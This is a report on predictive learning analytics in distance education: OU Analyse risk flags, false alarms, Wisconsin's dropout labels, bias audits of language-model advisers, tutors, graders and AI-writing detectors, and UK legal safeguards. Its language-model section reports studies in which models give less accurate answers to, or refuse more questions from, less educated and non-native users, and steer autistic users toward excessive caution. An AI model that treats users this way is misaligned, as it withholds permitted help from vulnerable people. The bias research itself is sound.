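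A fourth student is marked green but will not submit. Nobody rings him, and the green rating may reassure a tutor who had begun to wonder about his silence. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* notes that traditional support often begins only when a student or teacher asks for it, typically when the difficulty is already acute. The OU educators whom Fernandez and colleagues interviewed had noticed that White students born in the UK tended to be more confident about seeking help, even when they were doing well, and that Black students were less confident. Black students may therefore lose more when the system misses them.

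The OU relies on tutors to catch the system's mistakes. Herodotou writes that it is up to the teacher to judge whether a prediction is valid and whether to get in touch. Tutors can do this only if they look at the dashboard. In *Empowering online teachers through predictive learning analytics*, Herodotou, Hlosta and colleagues studied 559 teachers on 15 OU modules, 189 of whom had access to OU Analyse. The students who benefited most had teachers who opened it in 10% to 40% of the weeks, or 3 to 12 weeks of a 30-week module, and contacted flagged students. These students did significantly better than the same teachers' students had done a year earlier without predictions. But the teachers chose how often to use the system, and those who used it regularly may have had more time for their students that year.

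### How distance students react to forecasts

Rets, Herodotou and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring critical factors of the perceived usefulness of a learning analytics dashboard*, showed 21 OU business students their own clicks, predicted grades and risk of not submitting. One was a 47-year-old woman who finished the module with a score of 88. The system had predicted a lower grade than she achieved on one assignment. She said she felt "a little bit undersold", as though the university did not believe in her ability to succeed. She was from an ethnic minority and did not have a wealthy background, and said it would be upsetting if the algorithm had marked her down for that or for her age.

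Other students were relieved. Some had been anxious before the interview and were surprised to find they were above average. Students over 40 tended to trust the dashboard less than younger ones. Several people objected that clicks do not show how much a student has understood.

However, most of these students received good news. Two thirds passed with distinction, compared with 14% of all students on the module, and only one failed. Other at-risk students did not volunteer. The interviews therefore show how capable students react to a forecast that is too low, but provide very little evidence of how struggling students react to an accurate one.

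*A Participatory Approach to Designing a Student-Facing Dashboard* (Herodotou, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) describes focus groups with 20 distance students, of whom eight had declared a disability and seven had previously withdrawn from a course. Five students found the idea of forecasting their next assignment score useful, seven found it less useful, and five were neutral. Some said that a poor forecast would push them to work harder. Others doubted that any forecast could account for illness or for studying from printouts, and one student had done well on a course despite being in hospital.

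The researchers showed students predictions displayed as weather, a growing tree and smiley faces. One student said a frowning face would be upsetting, but liked the tree because it showed room to grow. Students were much keener on features that offered help. Nine wanted recommendations of what to study for the next assignment and eight wanted a link to their tutor, with one student against each. The dashboards belonged to imaginary students, so a real warning might feel worse.

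Students may accept a phone call more easily than a symbol on a screen. Fernandez and colleagues interviewed 12 students and educators, most of whom thought that getting in touch showed care. One, a very independent learner, said it could annoy people who had chosen the OU because they wanted little contact. Some of the students had not known that tutors could see predictions about them.

Evidence from outside distance education suggests that the words used to flag students also matter. *Quantifying the effects of the 'at-risk' label*, a dissertation on American college students, found that those who reported being labelled this way more often had a poorer view of their own academic ability and a weaker sense of belonging. Struggling students may attract more labels, so the labels may not have caused these feelings. In Wisconsin, where the state labelled some school pupils "high risk" of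 not graduating, former pupils objected strongly when journalists asked them about it. Kennise Perry, who thought her schools had probably seen her as high risk, credited her success to people who gave her a second chance. "You're already labeling them," she said of the system in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). Two Black students wrote in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) that the words "high risk" do not motivate anyone to graduate.

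### When a tutor expects less

A flag can also affect a student who never hears about it, because a teacher's high or low expectations of a student help to bring about the expected result. This is called the Pygmalion effect, or expectation effect. In a 1960s experiment, researchers told teachers at an American primary school that certain pupils, whom they had picked at random, were about to make rapid progress. In the youngest classes, those pupils later gained more on an intelligence test than their classmates.

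Critics attacked the experiment's tests and statistics, but later research has found that teachers' expectations do affect pupils' results. The effects are usually modest and tend to fade with time. Teachers' expectations match pupils' results mostly because teachers judge pupils fairly accurately, not because the expectations change the results. The effects seem larger for grades that teachers award than for standardised tests, and there is some evidence that they are stronger for pupils from stigmatised groups.

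These findings come mainly from classrooms, where a teacher can show low expectations by asking a pupil easier questions or waiting less time for an answer. An OU tutor has fewer such opportunities but does mark the student's assignments, and the research gives most reason for concern about marking. OU Analyse can predict the grade of the next assignment as well as whether the student will submit it. According to Fernandez and colleagues, some OU faculties have switched off the grade predictions as a precaution, because a low one might influence the tutor's marking. There is no published evidence that predicted grades have lowered anyone's marks at the OU.

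Under this precaution, tutors don't see predicted grades, so they get no warning about a student who submits everything but is heading for low marks. A faculty could instead show predicted grades to a support adviser who does not mark the work, or hide them from tutors until marking is finished.

### A pilot on three modules

Between autumn 2019 and summer 2020, the OU tested whether acting on flags would help in three science and technology modules with over 1,500 students. Nineteen tutors used OU Analyse, and the university asked them to contact students who seemed likely to miss one of the first three assignments or score badly on it. The comparison group was students whose tutors did not use the system.

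Fernandez and colleagues report that students of the tutors who used it were 7% more likely to pass, and also had higher overall scores. The 7% is an estimate after adjusting for other influences on success. The actual pass rates were closer together for students as a whole:

| Students | Tutor used OU Analyse | Tutor did not | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 61% | 3 |
| From the most deprived areas | 58% | 54% | 4 |
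| From ethnic minorities | 55% | 45% | 10 |

The benefit was larger for students from deprived areas, and statistically significant. For ethnic minority students the difference was larger still but not significant, which the researchers attribute to the small number of these students in the pilot. If there were 50 in the pilot group and 150 in the comparison group, for example, a difference of 10 points would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so the real effect could be very large or zero. There were too few Black students to examine separately.

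The pilot was a quasi-experiment, meaning that tutors were not randomly assigned to use the system. Random assignment would have tended to balance keen and reluctant tutors between the groups. Instead, the researchers had to adjust for differences they could measure, including tutors' experience and the pass rates of their previous students. They could not fully adjust for tutors' enthusiasm or how much time they had that year. With only 19 tutors, a few unusually good ones could produce a three-point gap.

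The comparison also can't separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the calls. The university asked the pilot tutors to contact students before three deadlines. Tutors in the comparison group might have done as well if they had received the same request and a plain list of students who had not logged in. Tutors also marked their own students' assignments, and a tutor who has just talked a student through a crisis may mark a little more generously, which could account for part of the higher scores.

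### Trials of contact

The OU has better evidence that contacting students works. *How Can Predictive Learning Analytics and Motivational Interventions Increase Student Retention* (Herodotou, Naydenova and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which the university used a separate model to find 630 undergraduates with a low probability of completing their studies, then randomly assigned them to two groups. Student support teams contacted 318 of them with motivational texts, phone calls and emails, while the other 312 served as a control group. Retention was significantly better in the contacted group, and the cost was low.

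Random assignment makes it unlikely that keener tutors or stronger students produced this result. The trial also measured the net effect of contact. Some of the 318 students would have stayed anyway, so they were contacted because of a false alarm. If contact discouraged any of them, the benefit to others outweighed that harm.

The trial did not test whether the predictions were needed. Everyone in it had a low predicted chance, so the same messages might also have helped students the university picked at random. Athey and colleagues' study of financial aid reminders suggests that students in the middle of the range sometimes gain more than those at the bottom.

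Two campus trials tested which kind of contact works best for flagged students, according to *New report using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions* from TASO, an English charity that evaluates ways to improve student outcomes. Sheffield Hallam University emailed all flagged students about the support available, and advisers also tried to phone a randomly chosen group. Nottingham Trent University tried to call one group up to twice and emailed the other an invitation to request a call. Neither university found a measurable difference in later engagement between its two groups.

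Every flagged student in these trials received either an email or a call, so the results cannot show whether contact itself helps. They suggest that a university short of advisers might start with an email and keep calls for students who reply or get worse. The trials revealed little about how flagged students felt, because only six of the 514 at Sheffield Hallam were interviewed (TASO, 2024).

### Accurate labels in Wisconsin schools

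Wisconsin ran a much larger system for schools, the Dropout Early Warning System, from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 details about each pupil in the years before high school to predict who would graduate on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined its predictions for about 215,000 pupils and whether the labels had improved graduation rates.

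The system ranked pupils well. Almost 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labelled high risk. But more than two thirds of the "high risk" labels were false alarms, because most pupils in Wisconsin graduate.

To measure the effect of a label, the researchers used a method called regression discontinuity. The system gave each pupil a predicted chance of graduating, added a margin of about 0.03 and applied the high-risk label if the total was below 0.785. A pupil with a score of 0.754 was therefore "high risk", while one with 0.756 was "moderate risk". Two such pupils are almost identical, so if those just below the line graduate more often than those just above it, the label and whatever help it brings are the likely cause. In the notation for outcomes with and without help, the effect is

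E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u = 0.785],

where u is the score plus the margin, and Y(high) and Y(moderate) show whether the same pupil would graduate with each label.

Based on 1,888 pupils close to the cutoff, the researchers estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points. A gain of that size would matter, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the data are also compatible with no effect. The estimate applies only to pupils near the cutoff, not to those with the lowest scores, who may have needed the most help.

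Schools may not have known what to do with the labels, which could explain the uncertain result. The state recommended attending to high-risk pupils first, but Liu and colleagues note that it did not prescribe how to act on the scores or systematically record what help pupils received. Researchers therefore can't tell whether pupils received help that didn't work or received no help at all.

The order of the list was also unfair, which the labels did not show. Among pupils with a real 80% chance of graduating, White pupils scored about 0.35 and other pupils about 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupils first, although both groups had the same risk of not graduating.

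Perdomo and colleagues question whether schools need individual predictions. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and adding individual details to the characteristics of a pupil's school and district improved the predictions only slightly. They argue that helping pupils in the schools with the worst prospects would raise graduation as much as helping those with the worst individual scores. They assume that help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting whole schools was also "much more actionable".

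The researchers warn against applying this result to places with different social patterns. An open university is one, because its students do not share a school or a neighbourhood. The module may be the nearest equivalent. If a few modules account for a large share of the missed assignments, extra tutorials for everyone on those modules would help without labelling anybody. But an OU module can include both school leavers and graduates, so individual records probably add more information than they did in Wisconsin.

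### Whether knowing creates a duty to act

Once a university's model gives a student an 80% risk of leaving, the university can no longer say it had no sign that she was struggling, as it could if it had never looked, and doing nothing becomes a decision. The argument for a duty to act is that the university has reason to think she is in difficulty, has collected her data and taken her fees, and may be able to help at modest cost.

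*Ethics and Learning Analytics* (2017), by Prinsloo of the University of South Africa and Slade of the OU, provides much of the moral basis for this view. They argue that higher education must use its data, and that universities should ask what is morally necessary as well as what is effective. They count inadvertent labelling among the harms universities must consider. They also describe a student's identity and performance as temporary, so a label should not follow the student for years.

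The main objection is that a university may flag far more students than it has the staff to help. If it flags 3,000 and can call only 500, the other 2,500 have a label and no support. People may expect less of them, and the university has examined their records without helping them. Not making predictions would avoid this, but the students would be in just as much difficulty and the shortage of advisers would be harder to see.

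Prinsloo and Slade discuss educational triage, a term borrowed from emergency medicine, as a way of deciding which students get support when there isn't enough for everyone. It requires a university to weigh students' interests and their freedom to refuse help against its own long-term finances, and to consider groups that have received too little support in the past. If the university can call only 500 students, it must also choose between those at highest risk and those whom a call would help most, and the two groups may barely overlap.

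A university with limited resources still has some duty to the students it flags. It can limit the flags it gives staff to the number they can act on, and send everyone else a message that offers support without mentioning risk. It also has a reason to make help easy to find for everyone, because it knows the system will miss many students but cannot identify them in advance.

### The price of a false alarm

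Most false alarms take little staff time. If tutors had spent 20 minutes on each of the 383 false alarms among OU Analyse's confident predictions, the total would have been about 128 hours, or seven and a half hours for each of the 17 modules. Acting on the predictions would also have let tutors speak to 2,671 students who were not going to submit.

Calling flagged students can do more harm than good if it discourages those who would have submitted anyway. Among 100 students with a 30% risk of missing an assignment, about 30 will miss it without help. If calls persuade three of them to submit but upset one in 20 of the other 70 so much that they give up, the university gains three submissions and loses three or four, leaving it slightly worse off. Judging by the OU's randomised trial, such a loss is unlikely for students with a low chance of completing. This is less certain if the university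 lowers the risk threshold for calls, because more of the flags will then be false alarms.

The harm from a false alarm depends partly on how the student learns of the flag. A tutor can ask how the assignment is going without mentioning a prediction, and drop the subject if the student says it is nearly finished. A student who sees a red symbol on her own screen has no chance to explain, and she may see it late at night with nobody to ask. A false alarm also does harm when it takes the last appointment from a student who needed it, or when the tutor has a low predicted grade in mind while marking.

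Repeated false alarms can also harm students, and some students get more of them than others. Suppose a module has six assignments and the system wrongly flags 5% of successful students before each one. If the errors were random, a successful student would get an average of one false alarm every three or four modules. But a student who works from printed books may have a 50% chance of being flagged each time, because her study method stays the same. She can expect three false alarms in a single module, and by the third call she may conclude that the university doubts her. If staff note after the first call that she studies from print, and the next person to see a flag can read that note, she could be spared the other two calls.

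## Bias in chatbots and language models that advise or judge students

OU Analyse sends its flags to a tutor, who can ignore them or ask the student what is going on, whereas chatbots answer students directly. Most of these chatbots now run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Language models can also tutor students and mark essays, and related software tries to detect whether a chatbot wrote a student's work.

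### Advice instead of a score

A risk model predicts one recorded outcome, such as a missed assignment, so a university can later count its false alarms and the students it missed. A language model's advice has no fixed outcome to check it against. Suppose two students each tell a chatbot that they are two weeks behind and ask whether to carry on. The second adds that she is 58 and left school at 16. The chatbot gives the first student a catch-up plan and suggests that the second defer until next year. Either answer could be sensible, no later record shows whether either was wrong, and neither student sees the other's answer.

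OU Analyse uses fields that the university has chosen, while a chatbot responds to whatever the student writes, including clues in the wording. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested questions about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries, and found that signs of the writer's race, gender and age consistently changed the answers. The OU deleted the ethnicity field from OU Analyse. The study did not cover education, but it suggests that deleting an age field would not be enough to make a chatbot ignore age.

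### Assistants at distance universities

IU International University of Applied Sciences (2026), based in Germany, offers an assistant called Syntea to more than 80,000 distance students. It combines tutoring with help in organising studies and what the university calls proactive support. In *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education*, Schaaff, Stierstorfer and Hekkel (2026) analysed how much 77,543 distance students used Syntea, by gender, age group and mode of study. They did not examine whether its answers were equally good for everyone.

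The UK's Open University has developed a prototype learning assistant. According to the university's *AI Digital Assistant (AIDA)* page, it will explain difficult concepts and produce quizzes with feedback at any hour. The university reports that students in a summer 2025 study retained more knowledge with AIDA. In Australia, the education company OES says Swinburne Online uses its learning assistant, Ask Alvie, in a number of course units.

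Many students also use general chatbots that their university does not control. In a survey of 491 online undergraduates at the University of Phoenix, 43.2% said they used tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini in their coursework (Hooper, 2026, *Generative AI and Online Student Success*). An audit of a university's own assistant would not cover the advice students get from these tools.

### The same question about a different student

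The standard test for bias is an identity swap. Researchers send a model the same question many times, changing only the description of the student, and compare the answers. This is easier than estimating how a risk score would change if a student had a disability, because researchers only have to rewrite a few words. But the swap leaves out how real students of different ages or backgrounds also write differently and ask different questions.

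A model can fairly give different answers to different students. A student who cares for a parent, for example, may need different advice about deadlines from one who does not. Comparing answers is most convincing as a test of bias when identity should make no difference, such as when the model rates the potential of students with identical marks.

Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, ran the largest recent test on educational advice. They told six models, including GPT-5.2, to act as an experienced American school counsellor and choose one of four answers to each question. The researchers wrote 900 short case descriptions, with three questions each. They then repeated every case with 14 labels, such as "low-income" or "Hispanic male", and once with just "a student". This produced 243,000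 answers, each worth 1 to 4 points. The measure of bias was

Δ = average score with the label − average score for "a student".

After correction for the number of tests, 111 of 756 comparisons (14.7%) showed a significant difference. Family income had the most consistent effect. In questions about life after school, where 1 meant service work and 4 a professional career, a low-income student with no other details scored 0.59 below the unlabelled student and an affluent one scored 0.39 above, a gap of almost one point. Race had mixed effects. In advice about college, for example, the models rated both Asian and African American girls above the unlabelled student.

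More information about the student usually reduced the differences. The average size of Δ, ignoring its direction, was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete details such as grades and attendance. A student who asks a general chatbot, "I'm a single mother on benefits, could I do a law degree?" tells it her circumstances but not her marks, which is close to the condition that produced the largest gaps. A university's own assistant could use her results, with her permission.

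However, comparing each group with an unlabelled student can be misleading. When the case description was vague and negative, nearly every label raised the score. If all labels raise it equally, the labelled groups are treated equally, and only students who disclose nothing are at a disadvantage.

Other tests of study advice were smaller or used weaker models. *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 25,000 recommendations of universities and programmes from three small open models. The models favoured institutions in richer countries and often followed gender stereotypes. But *From Interests to Insights* (2024) found that a course recommender's top three suggestions were the same whatever sex, race or sexuality the student stated. *Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising at the University of Maryland* (Kartholy and Panchal, 2025) also found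 that the campus university's chatbot, which was designed to limit bias, showed no stereotyping in a small sample.

### Disability, language and earlier education

Researchers have studied race and gender more than the characteristics that matter most at an open university. Some of the evidence on disability comes from *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024). Weissburg, Anand and colleagues gave models only one characteristic of a student and asked them to choose or write an explanation suited to that student. Bias was greatest for income and disability, and lowest for sex and race. Its direction depended on the task. GPT-4o chose harder news articles for "physically disabled" students than for "able-bodied" ones, but wrote simpler explanations for disabled students. An audit of only one task would therefore have been misleading about the other.

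*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested everyday advice, such as whether to go out for drinks with colleagues. The study collected 345,000 answers from six models, with and without a statement that the user was autistic. On average, the statement made the models about 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining about 16% of the time without the statement and about 74% with it.

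The researchers also interviewed 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about whether such caution was harmful. One appreciated advice that might prevent burnout, while another was furious that a model advised against asking someone out. A distance student who mentions autism when asking whether to join an online tutorial might get similarly cautious advice, though the researchers did not test this.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions, varying the user's education and English proficiency. On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. On the science questions, GPT-4 was only slightly less accurate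 for less educated users, and the difference was not statistically significant. Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. The biographies were mostly machine-written and exaggerated, so real students might see smaller differences.

First language also affected tutoring in *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026). Five models taught mathematics, physics and chemistry to a simulated school pupil, and another model judged whether they spotted mistakes and offered useful next steps. The researchers compared pairs of lessons on the same question using an effect size, r, which is 0 when the differences balance out and 1 or −1 when every difference favours the same group. For first language in physics, the average size of r was 0.28 for a DeepSeek model and 0.21 for GPT-5-mini. Gender and family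 income generally had smaller effects.

These averages ignore direction, so they do not show that non-native speakers got worse teaching. Chance also inflates them. GPT-5-mini taught 150 physics questions, and with that many pairs, an unbiased tutor would still have an average r of about 0.08. The language gap is well above that level, but some of the smaller gaps are not.

No published identity-swap test of study advice appears to vary age or caring duties. The nearest evidence on age comes from job applications. *FairCoder* (2025) found that most models favoured younger applicants when asked to write code for scoring them. In college admissions, the models also gave higher scores to applicants whose parents had advanced degrees.

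### Marking essays and predicting dropout

A language model that marks essays can infer some of a student's details from the writing alone. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested GPT-4o on a public collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays. When the model gave a definite answer about whether the writer was a native English speaker, it was right 75% to 87% of the time. On some sets of essays, its scoring error for non-native speakers was larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. Removing names from assignments would not rule out this bias.

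*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) reviews 70 studies of language models in education. In one of them, Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical pieces of writing with different descriptions of the pupil. Scores tended to be lower when the pupil was described as coming from a low-income family or a struggling school. A university can avoid this particular problem by not giving the marking system any description of the student.

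The review's evidence on dropout is less relevant here because it comes from ordinary risk models rather than language models. The review cites a study by Rzepka that found bias in predictions for more than 52,000 online learners. Those predictions came from a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method (which compares each learner with the most similar past ones) and a simple neural network. If a university used a language model to predict who will withdraw, it could check the predictions against later records and compare error rates between groups in the usual way.

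### Software that detects AI writing

AI-writing detectors mislabel students more directly, because a wrong label can lead to an accusation of cheating. Many detectors use perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. Chatbots tend to produce predictable text, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which can also make their text predictable.

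In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven AI detectors on essays written by people for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but almost none of the essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the study as a chapter. The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language. But the detectors wrongly labelled fewer TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich their vocabulary, and more American essays after those were simplified. This is good evidence that word choice caused at least part of the difference in error rates.

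Later findings qualify this result. In its own assessment of the detector it sells to universities, Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than the detector's 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Most essays at a distance university are longer than that, but forum posts and short answers may not be. The same paper also reports anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors have mistaken autistic students' writing for a chatbot's.

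The pattern can also vary by language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native writers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native writers, the reverse of the English result. A detector that relies on perplexity would therefore be less likely to flag non-native writers of Czech. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares original and language-edited versions of the same academic texts, which holds author and content constant and is a stricter design than comparing two groups of writers.

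Even a small difference in error rates could matter. Suppose 1,000 students submit honest essays, 100 of them in a second language, and a detector wrongly labels 1% of the native writers and 10% of the second-language writers. It would wrongly label nine native writers and ten second-language writers, so a tenth of the students would receive more than half of the false accusations.

Relying on tutors' judgement instead would not remove the problem. Delikoura and colleagues cite an experiment in which teachers often misjudged whether a pupil or ChatGPT had written a text, and were overconfident in their answers. *BAID* (2025) cites research suggesting that racial stereotypes also affect whom people suspect.

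### How far results from older models still apply

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies, and exact figures for one model do not apply to another. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' test, GPT-4 refused almost no questions, unlike Claude Opus. In Adamczyk and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 showed no significant overall bias for 13 of the 14 labels. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company, was close to the average for all six models, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest gaps by social class. A university therefore cannot assume that a cheaper version of a model is as fair as the version researchers tested.

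More capable models are not always fairer. Among Zhao and colleagues' five tutors, the weakest reacted least to explicit labels but strongly to pupils' names in physics. Extra training in how to teach increased one model's first-language gap in all three subjects.

Bias by family income has appeared in several generations of models. *Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations* (Zheng, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 was 30% less likely to recommend science and technology degrees to disadvantaged students than to others. (Delikoura and colleagues' review misstates this as better-off students being 30% more likely to get such a recommendation, but the original figure implies 43%.) Weissburg and colleagues found income bias in the leading models of 2024, and Adamczyk and colleagues found it again in 2026, though almost none in GPT-5.2. Income is therefore a sensible characteristic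 to test first in a new assistant.

A distance university could run an identity-swap test using real questions from its students. For example, 100 questions, each asked with ten student descriptions and repeated five times, would produce 5,000 answers. The descriptions could include a carer, a 60-year-old and someone who left school at 16. Staff would need to read a sample of the answers, because software can detect that two answers differ but may not detect when the difference is useful to the student. The university would also have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

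## Institutional and legal safeguards

Someone at a university has to order tests of its software, decide how much error is acceptable and act on the results. The Open University wrote down its rules for predictive systems in 2014. According to Times Higher Education's *Lecturer calls for clarity in use of learning analytics* (2014), it was probably the first UK institution to publish a policy on the ethical use of student data for learning analytics.

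### Limiting the uses of a score

The Open University's *Using information to support student learning* explained the 2014 policy's eight principles to students. One principle required the purpose and boundaries of learning analytics to be well defined and visible. Another warned against defining students wholly by their data. The document also said that predictions reflect the past, that some people will never follow the typical pattern, and that staff should guard against stereotyping. These principles address two kinds of mislabelling: treating a forecast as a description of the student, and using a score meant to guide phone calls to steer someone towards an easier module.

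The Open University's *Data Ethics Policy* (2023), which replaced an earlier policy, covers any use of AI or large-scale data science meant to prompt action towards selected people or groups. Staff who want to use data in a new way must assess the ethical impact, and a Data Ethics Group can grant or withhold a favourable opinion. The University Secretary accepts or rejects any remaining risks.

The newer policy names the people who can stop a proposal, but it does not repeat the warning about stereotyping. Its procedure also depends on staff recognising when they are doing something new. An adviser who starts using an existing score to talk students out of a full-time load may not think of this as a data project.

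No one appears to have published a comparison of mislabelling before and after either policy. The case for limiting uses rests mainly on examples such as Navigate, the American advising software that showed "less risky" subjects beside a student's risk of leaving. In DSIT's report on the Fairness Innovation Challenge, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Great Britain's equality regulator, suggests first checking whether there is a clear need and whether only an AI system can meet it.

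### Collecting personal details for audits

A university can't find out whether its model misses more disabled students than others unless it knows which students are disabled. UK data protection law treats ethnicity and health as special category data, which a university may process only if it meets an extra legal condition. The Data Protection Act 2018 provides one for reviewing equality of opportunity or treatment, but that condition does not cover measures or decisions about a particular person. A university can therefore rely on it to count missed students by ethnicity, but needs another condition to use ethnicity in deciding whom to call.

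In DSIT's report, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, says developers should not avoid essential sensitive data just because using it requires meeting an extra condition. Its discussions with the OU focused on giving tutors and administrators access to different data. The ICO thinks such controls make students more confident about sharing sensitive details. A student who fears that a tutor will see a mental health condition may not disclose it, and an audit would then count the student in the wrong group.

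The ICO also says the OU's work showed that including special category data in predictions can improve results for students with several disadvantages. The report gives no figures, and the OU's earlier audit found no significant loss of accuracy when it removed ethnicity from the model. The evidence therefore supports collecting such data for audits more strongly than for predictions.

Synthetic data, which developers generate to resemble real records, can replace personal details in some tests. Another project in the Fairness Innovation Challenge used a language model to write hundreds of nearly identical CVs with different names, then checked which ones other models ranked highest. But invented records can't show how many real disabled students a model misses, because the outcomes in them are invented too.

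Audits also need data on more than protected characteristics. If a university never asks which students study from print or care for a relative, it can't check whether the system makes more errors about them, even if its records of age and ethnicity are complete.

### Monitoring errors after release

FairAI4EdTech, the OU's government-funded project on fairness in learning analytics, ran until March 2025. Its team chose two fairness measures for OU Analyse, equal opportunity and the difference in statistical parity, and found varying levels of gender and disability bias across modules. According to DSIT, the team concluded that fairness also changes over time and between groups of students, so universities should monitor it continuously.

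Monitoring can detect mislabelling that begins after a model's release, for example when a new course design changes how much students click or earlier calls distort the training records. Many of the OU's modules would probably need separate checks, since each has its own model. The DSIT report does not give the size of the gaps or the number of students they are based on, so some of the variation may be due to chance, and a gap in statistical parity is not necessarily an error.

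Some of the people who assessed the system had also built it. The Open University lists Bayer, the technical lead of OU Analyse, among the project team, and his doctorate was about the system. Developers have the records and know where errors may arise, but they have an interest in the system's success. The EHRC and ICO supported the project and advised its team, which is different from auditing the model.

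The project also produced guidance for other universities. The Open University's *Responsible AI Framework for Learning Analytics in Higher Education Institutions* (2024), version 0.1, lists actions for each stage from collecting data to monitoring a live system. At the start, for example, a university should choose a definition of fairness and decide who is responsible for what. Before releasing a system, it should test both the algorithm and its effect on students' results. The team calls the framework incomplete because they found few examples of universities putting such principles into practice.

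DSIT reported in December 2025 that the project had combined its lessons in a public framework. The project announced in the Open University's *Responsible AI Framework for Learning Analytics in Higher Education* that a final version was under review and would appear soon. In August 2026, still only version 0.1 was available on the Open University's *Outcomes* page.

Monitoring protects students only if someone is required to act on the results. Morales Tirado, Mulholland and Fernandez (2024) reviewed 45 studies in *Towards an Operational Responsible AI Framework for Learning Analytics in Higher Education* and found no clear rules on who should act when a system causes harm. A university could name one person with the power to switch off a module's predictions. It may be able to do little else with bought-in software, as McConvey and colleagues found when they tried to correct scores without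 changing the model.

### When a correction may be unlawful

The Equality Act 2010 applies in England, Scotland and Wales, and covers how universities teach students and provide services to them. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A rule of calling only students with few clicks could be indirect discrimination if it regularly leaves out disabled students who need help.

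Correcting one kind of discrimination may create another. DSIT warns that purely technical approaches to bias "may risk breaching UK equalities law", and that reweighing may look like positive discrimination. If a university sets a lower risk threshold for calling students in one group, some students outside the group will not get a call, even though group members at the same risk would.

The legal position depends on the characteristic:

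- If the groups differ by age, the university can defend the lower threshold by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.
- If they differ by ethnicity, that defence is not available for direct discrimination. The university would have to rely on the Act's rules on positive action, which allow proportionate steps to help a group that is at a disadvantage or has different needs.
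- If the lower threshold is for disabled students, non-disabled students can't claim disability discrimination because of it, since the Act allows more favourable treatment of disabled people.

Universities must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled students, and publicly funded ones must consider the effect of their policies on equality. For a student who can't use the website with a screen reader, accessible materials would be a better remedy than a different threshold. Offering help to all students without assigning them to groups avoids most of these difficulties.

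### Training tutors to question a flag

Tutors need to know what a score measures before they can question it. Training can explain that a red rating means a student is at risk of missing one assignment, and that a student with few clicks may be working offline. This can help tutors avoid treating a forecast as a judgement of ability or motivation, and may reduce the risk that they expect less of flagged students.

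In focus groups held by FairAI4EdTech, tutors generally trusted the alerts, but the team concluded that training and professional judgement helped to protect them from relying on predictions uncritically. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because focus groups only record what tutors say about their decisions. The published summary does not report how often tutors overruled a flag, whether they were right, or whether they treated some groups of students differently. A university could find out by recording each tutor's decision about a flag and comparing it with the student's outcome.

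Many tutors have not used the system. According to a notice for an Open University seminar, more than a third of the university's educators used OU Analyse. The university's *Vice-Chancellor endorses the EAI Dashboard* (2022) reports that the vice-chancellor sent tutors a video message asking those not using the dashboard to start. Some tutors keep their own records or rely on student support teams, according to *Partnering with educators to take advantage of tools*, published by SoLAR, a society for learning analytics researchers. A tutor's own notes may explain a student's silence better than the model does, but they do not protect the student from errors in predictions that other staff use.

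### Telling students and hearing their side

Under the 2014 policy, students effectively agreed to the use of their data when they registered. The university called this "informed consent", but students who did not know that tutors could see predictions about them were not properly informed. The 2023 policy requires the university to publish information about its use of data and explain it in a way students can understand, with exceptions for confidentiality and competitive advantage. Neither policy guarantees that students read the explanation. The FairAI4EdTech framework suggests using questionnaires or interviews to test what students know, but Morales Tirado and colleagues found that researchers had not yet evaluated measures to improve transparency.

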